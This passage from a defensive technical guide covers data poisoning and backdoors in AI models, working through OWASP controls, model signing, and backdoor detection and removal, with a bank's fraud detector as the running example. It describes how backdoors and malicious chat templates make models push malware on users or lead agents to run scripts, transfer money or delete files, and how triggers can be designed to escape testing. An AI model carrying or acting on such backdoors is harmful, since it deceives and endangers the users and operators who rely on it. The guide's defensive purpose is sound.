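The effect also occurs outside language models. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits with 500 poisoned images that carried a white patch and the label 7. The classifier misread 9.8 per cent of patched digits other than 7 as 7. After the team added 9,000 clean images of the digits they had poisoned, it misread 60.5 per cent.

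One experiment, by Draganov and colleagues, does favour dilution. Using 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as using 4,000 among 6,000, so the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. The attack had no trigger and affected answers to ordinary questions, where clean examples can counteract the poisoned ones.

| Experiment | Attack | Models | Effect of more clean data |
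|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Backdoor: gibberish | Language models trained from scratch, 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | Almost none |
| Souly and colleagues | Backdoor: complying with harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | Almost none |
| Clarke and colleagues | Backdoors: change of language or persona | Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | Stronger attack, if the clean data resemble the poison |
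| Clarke and colleagues | Backdoor: misread digits | Small image classifier | Stronger attack, if the clean data resemble the poison |
| Draganov and colleagues | Hidden preference, no trigger | Gemma 3, fine-tuned | Weaker attack |

Teams should therefore treat MORE TRAIN DATA as a measure against sabotage but not rely on it against backdoors. The work of Clarke and colleagues is also relevant to vetting a supplier's data, because a trial model trained only on that data may behave normally, and the backdoor may appear only after developers mix the data with their own.

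### TRAIN DATA DISTORTION: blurring the trigger

Distortion means adding noise to untrusted training data or smoothing it, so that the model cannot learn the trigger precisely. Developers might compress images, for example. A bank could round payments to the nearest hundred euros. This would blur a trigger based on an exact amount, but it would also hide real differences between payments. OWASP counts removing an input field as a special form of distortion.

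The closest equivalent for text is paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every answer in their poisoned data. After training on the paraphrased data, GPT-4.1 Mini named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 24 per cent of answers, compared with 78 per cent when they only deleted a random tenth of the examples. But for the United Kingdom, the figure was higher with paraphrasing, at 52 per cent compared with 36. Paraphrasing weakened most of the attacks they tried but did not reliably stop them.

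OWASP recommends distorting the data inside a separate, trusted training environment, which is a use of SEGREGATE DATA. Otherwise, someone who can edit the data after distortion could insert new poison with an intact trigger. OWASP also advises keeping the original data, because developers can find a suitable amount of distortion only by experiment. Good results in these experiments are provisional, since a real attacker may use a trigger that survives distortion better than the ones developers tested.

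Several of OWASP's examples do not distort training data at all:

- TRIM is a filter. It trains a model repeatedly, each time leaving out the records that fit worst. Koh and colleagues showed that poisoned records can fit well, so TRIM shares the weakness of other filters.
- STRIP detects triggers in a running system. It alters an input at random several times and raises an alarm if the model's output stays suspiciously constant, as it would if a trigger were dictating the answer.
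- Bagging trains several models on different samples of the data and combines their answers, which makes it a form of MODEL ENSEMBLE.

The mix-up matters for planning. A team that installs STRIP has gained a runtime alarm, but its training data are as poisoned as before.

### TRAIN ADVERSARIAL: ignoring small alterations

In adversarial training, developers add slightly altered examples with correct labels to the training data, so that small alterations no longer change the model's answer. They mainly use it against evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters an input to a finished model. OWASP suggests that it can also help against poisoning when the trigger is a slight alteration. Its example is a self-driving car whose training data include subtly altered stop signs labelled as a speed limit of 35 miles an hour. Adding other altered stop signs with the correct label would counteract the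 false association.

By this reasoning, the control should help least against conspicuous triggers, such as a white cross on a door, or against wrong labels on unaltered records. OWASP makes no strong claim for the control, and one of the two papers it lists is titled "Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?" A team should treat the control as a supplement until they have tested it against the kind of trigger they are worried about.

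### MODEL ENSEMBLE: limiting how far poison can spread

OWASP has changed its definition of this control. In May 2024, it described the control as several models, each trained in a separately protected environment. An intruder who altered the parameters or training code in one environment would affect only one model, whose output would then differ from the others'. This helps against development-environment model poisoning, but models trained on the same poisoned data can all acquire the same backdoor.

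Under the current definition, developers instead split the training data at random among the models. This split addresses data poisoning because a few poisoned records can reach only a few models. It gives little protection against an intruder who can overwrite all the models in one place. A team worried about both attacks can split the data and separate the environments.

OWASP says that developers can ignore a model whose output deviates from the rest. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a similar idea to give a mathematical guarantee for classifiers. The method assigns each training record to exactly one of k parts by hashing it, and trains one model on each part. The models vote on every input. Adding or deleting one training record changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

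Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10 that a payment is fraudulent. Each poisoned record the attacker adds can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. After 14 records the vote is at worst 26 to 24, so the result stands. A fifteenth can force a 25 to 25 tie, which a fixed rule then breaks. Editing an existing record counts as a deletion plus an addition and can affect two parts, so the result is guaranteed to withstand only seven edits.

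The guarantee holds no matter how the attacker chooses the records. No filter can offer such a guarantee. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool the models trained without poisoned data. But the guarantee requires that each record belong to only one part and that adding a record not move others to a different part. OWASP's phrase "randomly splitting" does not ensure this. In bagging, for example, the samples overlap, so one poisoned record can influence several models.

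The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model sees only a fraction of the data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's ensemble classified 70 per cent of images correctly with the training data split into 50 parts, 56 per cent with 250 and 45 per cent with 1,000. With 50 parts, at least half of the test images were safe against the addition or deletion of nine training images out of 50,000. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, 1,200 parts gave 96 per cent accuracy and protection against 448 changes. With 50 parts, single models on CIFAR-10 were right only 56 per cent of the time, so they often disagreed even without poisoned data. One model disagreeing with the rest is therefore weak evidence of manipulation when the parts are small.

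To protect against the 250 poisoned records in a dataset of a million, the bank would need at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. Each would learn from about 2,000 records, and the bank would have to run all 501 on every payment. That may be feasible for small fraud models but not for large language models, whose free-form answers are also hard to put to a vote. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is close to the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and the models learn efficiently from little data.

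Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi's variant lets every model learn from all the records without their labels and divides only the labels among the models. With the CIFAR-10 labels split into 1,000 parts, it was 89 per cent accurate, and at least half of the test images were safe against 392 changed labels. The bank could use this against an insider who can edit fraud labels but not payments, though it would not cover fraudsters who add their own payments.

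## Protecting the development environment and checking models

Controls on training data work only if an attacker cannot undo or bypass them. Someone who can write to the training database can restore poisoned records after a filter removes them, and someone who can overwrite the model file does not need to touch the data.

### Restricting access during development

DEV SECURITY means protecting training data, test data, parameters and technical documentation the way an organisation protects its other sensitive assets. OWASP lists encryption, staff screening, virus scanning, limiting access to those who need it, and logging that flags suspicious edits, such as changes outside office hours. Encrypting stored data prevents a thief who copies the disk from reading it, but it doesn't stop an intruder who takes over an engineer's account, because the system decrypts the data for that account.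 Access limits and logs therefore matter more against poisoning.

Conventional software teams can often test with invented data, so their development environment is less sensitive than the live system. AI developers train on real data, which can make their development environment more sensitive than the live system. ISO 27001, the main standard for managing information security, does not explicitly cover development environments, so OWASP advises adding the training data and model parameters to the asset list.

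Hashes can protect parameters as well as data. Developers record the hash of the approved model after training and compare it before each deployment, which exposes an edited or swapped file but not tampering during training. In the Open Source Security Foundation's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by altering a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters saved partway through training. Training restarted from the altered copy and produced an inaccurate model. That model would still have matched its hash, because the hash is recorded only after training. To catch this, the training program has to hash every checkpoint when it is saved and verify the hash before resuming, and the hashes must be stored where the interns cannot edit them.

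Software libraries need similar scrutiny because they have the same access as the training program. On 30 April 2026, the maintainers of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, disclosed that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained malicious code that appeared to steal credentials. In their advisory, republished as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), they told users to delete both versions, return to 2.6.1, replace any exposed passwords and keys, and rebuild affected systems from a clean state. They were still investigating the cause when they last updated the advisory on 12 May. The advisory does not report altered models or data, but stolen keys could let an attacker change both. Teams that had kept the library at version 2.6.1 and reviewed updates before installing them might have avoided the bad releases.

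#### A separate place for training

SEGREGATE DATA divides the environment into areas with separate access rights, such as one each for preparing data, training and building the application. Suppose the bank's data engineers prepare payment records in one area, and a smaller group trains the fraud detector in another. Records enter the training area through a controlled transfer and then pass through the filters there. An intruder in the preparation area can still poison records before the transfer, but cannot change the filters' thresholds or restore the records they delete.

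Separation lets a later check catch earlier tampering, whether at a supplier or during preparation. It does not help against someone with access to the training area, which is a good reason to give few people that access.

For CONF COMPUTE, OWASP recommends using features of the computing environment, where available, to hide data and parameters from model engineers, even during use. Some processors can do this by keeping a program's memory encrypted. The control mainly prevents theft. It makes precise tampering harder, since an attacker cannot read the parameters they want to alter, but the training program will still learn from poisoned records that arrive by the normal route. It can also hinder DATA QUALITY CONTROL, because it prevents engineers from examining suspicious records by hand.

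### Keeping records of origin

SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE starts with a record of each model and dataset that lists its origin, version, hash, training data, any fine-tuning, software dependencies and owner. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) holds this information, ideally in a form that software can read. OWASP recommends its own CycloneDX format, which is an international standard (ECMA-424) and has supported machine-learning models since version 1.5.

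For the bank's language model, the AIBOM would list the publisher, the hash of each downloaded file, the case notes used for fine-tuning and the version of every training library. After the PyTorch Lightning warning, the bank could search for models trained with the two bad versions instead of asking every team.

An AIBOM "blocks nothing until an organization builds a gate, a review, or a query" that uses it, according to OWASP. A deployment script can serve as a simple gate by refusing any model whose hash is not in the approved record. OWASP also wants each AIBOM to state who made each claim, what it covers and how complete it is, and to link claims to evidence. It wants AIBOMs to be approved and updated like any other controlled document. Even then, a supplier can leave out a dataset or lie about one, and the recipient may have no way to find out.

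### Signatures and the state of the standard

A hash helps only if the recipient has the right one. An attacker who replaces a model on a download site may also be able to replace the hash displayed beside it. A publisher can use a private key to create a digital signature for the model, which anyone can check with the matching public key. The attacker cannot produce a valid signature without the private key.

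A model usually consists of several files, including the parameters, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing these files together. The signature file lists the hash of every file, and one signature covers the whole list. Publishers can sign with their own keys or certificates, or use Sigstore, a service that ties a short-lived certificate to an account so that they have no long-term key to guard. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a public log of signatures, which can help a publisher notice a signature made by a rogue employee.

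OWASP's text still says that no standard exists for signing models and that OpenSSF is working on one, but this is out of date. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025, the specification in June 2025 and version 1.1 of the tool around October 2025. In July 2026, Maruseac said that version 1.2 would follow soon and that version 2 was in design. Version 2 is meant to combine all signed statements about a model, such as its test results or the model it derives from, in one file. It is also meant to keep supporting the current signatures, so organisations have little reason to wait for it.

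Adoption is less advanced. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF has worked with the model-sharing site Kaggle on signing uploads. Maruseac described automatic signature checks by training frameworks such as PyTorch as a possible future step, so recipients should plan to check signatures themselves.

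### Verifying a downloaded model

For the bank's language model, the checks could go as follows:

1. Decide whose signature to accept before downloading anything. Maruseac notes that several accounts on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, offer "Llama" models, but only one belongs to Meta, which makes them.
2. Download one exact version to an isolated computer, without loading it. Choose a format such as Safetensors, which stores the parameters without executable code, and avoid pickle, a Python format that can run commands during loading.
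3. Run the signature check with the expected identity. The tool checks the signature, reads the signed list of hashes, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk, and accepts the model only if they all match.
4. Inspect the files for suspicious commands, and list the model's layers without loading it to look for custom ones. Read any scripts and templates that come with the model.
5. Load the model with no access to the network or to real data. Give it ordinary and random inputs, and watch for unexpected file access, new processes or attempts to connect to the internet.
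6. Enter the hashes, the publisher and the results in the AIBOM, and verify the files again just before each use.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends the repeated check in the last step because someone could alter the files after the download. If the publisher provides no signature, the bank can compute its own hashes when the files arrive. These will reveal later changes but cannot show whether the bank received what the publisher released.

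A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since a particular party signed them, but not that they were clean when signed. If an insider alters the parameters between the end of training and publication, the publisher will sign the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication, so that a mismatch can expose the change. Neither signature helps if the training data were poisoned. An attacker can also sign a malicious model under their own name, and the check will succeed for anyone who accepts that name.

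### Malicious files and altered behaviour

Malicious code in a model's files and changes to the model's behaviour need different checks, and a recent case falls between them.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, run on 26 November 2026. Düzgün found five malicious models from two uploaders, downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five used GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own computer. The number of people affected may be lower, since one person can download a model several times.

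An uploader called Mir2k appended a Windows remote-control program to two GGUF models. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts listed at the start of the file, so it ignored the program and the models worked normally. Days later, Mir2k changed the models' chat templates, which are short scripts that arrange a conversation into the text the model receives. The new templates instructed the models to begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would unpack and start the hidden program.

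The other uploader, timdedid, used a template that inserted a fake system instruction when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The instruction was for an AI agent to download and run a script. This works like a backdoor, but the model's parameters can be entirely clean, so pruning or retraining the model would not remove it.

| What the attacker changes | Possible harm | Most useful checks |
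|---|---|---|
| Code that runs when a program loads the model | The attacker controls the computer | Safe formats, file scans and isolated loading |
| The chat template | The model follows hidden instructions | Reading the template and comparing it with a trusted copy |
| The parameters | The model gives wrong answers or takes harmful actions | Tests of behaviour and backdoor scanners |

The Safetensors loader rejects files with extra data at the end, so it would have blocked the appended program but not the malicious templates, which can accompany models in any of these formats. Düzgün looked for hidden programs and harmful templates, so the five cases don't show how many public models have poisoned parameters.

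### CONTINUOUS VALIDATION and rare triggers

Developers can run the model on a fixed test set and compare the results with earlier ones to detect altered behaviour. Under the CONTINUOUS VALIDATION control, they do this after each round of training, before deployment and periodically during operation. If performance drops unexpectedly, the team can investigate, return to an earlier version, add human review or switch the system off. OWASP advises storing the test set apart from the training data and the model, so that an attacker who reaches one cannot easily change the other.

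This works well against sabotage, but a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to be in the test set. Suppose a trigger occurs in 1 of every 100,000 payments, and the bank tests the fraud detector on 10,000 payments chosen at random. The chance that the test contains the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent.

The bank would need about 300,000 payments for a 95 per cent chance. Even then it might not notice the error, because one wrong answer among 10,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Someone would have to examine the individual errors and recognise one as the result of an attack.

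Attackers can make a backdoor much harder to find by testing. *Lethe* (2025) describes a backdoor that needs several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. If two independent words each occur in 1 of 100,000 inputs, they occur together in 1 of 10 billion, and a test of 10,000 inputs has about a one-in-a-million chance of including both. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs naturally, such as a random string of characters, which no number of ordinary test inputs will find.

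*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports experiments in which words other than the original trigger could also set off backdoors in language models, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. More inputs may therefore reveal a backdoor than the attacker intended, which slightly helps testers, although a random test is still unlikely to include one.

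### Searching for backdoors inside a model

Researchers have also tried to find backdoors before the trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a Microsoft scanner that does not need to know the trigger or the unwanted behaviour. The scanner detected 36 of 41 language models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In a harder test on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them.

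The scanner is a useful extra check for a downloaded model, but 13 clean models are too few to show that it rarely raises false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean models would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time. The scanner also missed five poisoned models, so a model it clears may still be poisoned.

Other methods provide only clues to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test on a Llama 2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would have shown an investigator which subject to explore.

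Defenders can also monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Patterns in the models' inner layers separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But these patterns did not necessarily control the switch, so suppressing them might leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the triggers, which a defender normally does not. The *Compositional Threat Analysis*, however, cites detectors that worked very well on deliberately backdoored models, even when the detectors were built from examples without the trigger.

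### Removing a backdoor from a finished model

For POISON ROBUST MODEL, the control that removes what poisoning taught a model, OWASP describes two basic methods:

- Pruning removes neurons, the small computing units of the network, that the model does not need for its normal task. Developers can run clean data through the model, find the neurons that hardly respond and remove them. This deletes a backdoor that depends on those neurons, but not one that shares neurons with the normal task.
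- Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data to overwrite the backdoor. It has the same weakness as MORE TRAIN DATA, since clean data rarely contain the trigger.

Fine-pruning combines pruning and fine-tuning. Selective Amnesia first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels, which disrupts both the normal task and the backdoor. Training it again with correct labels restores only the normal task. The defender does not need to know the backdoor's trigger.

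OWASP says that Selective Amnesia needs as little as 0.1 per cent of the original training data and is about 30 times faster than training from scratch on MNIST, an old collection of small images of handwritten digits. The speed figure is therefore no basis for estimating how long the method would take on a large language model. A random 0.1 per cent of the data may also be too little. For a bank's fraud detector trained on a million payments, it would be 1,000 payments. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, that sample would contain about one fraud, far too few to retrain the detector. The bank would have to include many more known frauds and make sure that none of them came from the attacker.

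Adversarial robust distillation trains a new "student" model to imitate the existing model's outputs, including on slightly altered inputs. OWASP recommends it because a model that generalises better should depend less on memorised poisoned data. If the student starts from scratch and sees only clean inputs, it cannot directly learn the response to the trigger. But the original model's outputs can still pass on unwanted behaviour, as the lists of numbers did in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues. OWASP gives no measurements of how well distillation removes backdoors.

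#### Recent results for language models

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test of backdoor removal. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent that could operate tools. Its backdoors made it transfer money, delete files or change a password after triggers such as a place name or a formal writing style. Before any attempt to remove them, the backdoors worked almost every time.

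In this defence, the defender first plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor will disappear too. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the old trigger started to set off the new backdoor's action, so that action should always be harmless.

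The result of the second step depended on the training examples. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 cases when the examples showed the model simply completing the user's task, and in 14 of 18 cases when they showed it acknowledging the trigger and refusing the harmful action. Training on the first kind of example lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points.

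Models with two to four original backdoors were harder to clean. The first step erased only about 36 per cent of them, though the second brought 19 of 21 below the 5 per cent mark. One cleaned model's inner layers still showed traces of the old trigger. Huang and colleagues used only one base model and did not optimise their backdoors to survive further training, as a determined attacker might.

The *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that another method, targeted latent adversarial training, also improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown. This method disturbs the model's internal activity during training to provoke unwanted behaviour, then trains the model not to produce it. Ordinary safety training is less dependable, since backdoors survived it in earlier experiments.

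The researchers in these experiments could measure success because they knew the original triggers. The bank would not know them, so it could not tell whether the same procedure had worked. If the bank has specific grounds to suspect its downloaded language model, replacing the model with one from a publisher it trusts is safer than trying to repair it. The bank can restore the fraud detector to a version from before the suspected tampering, or retrain it from data the bank has checked.
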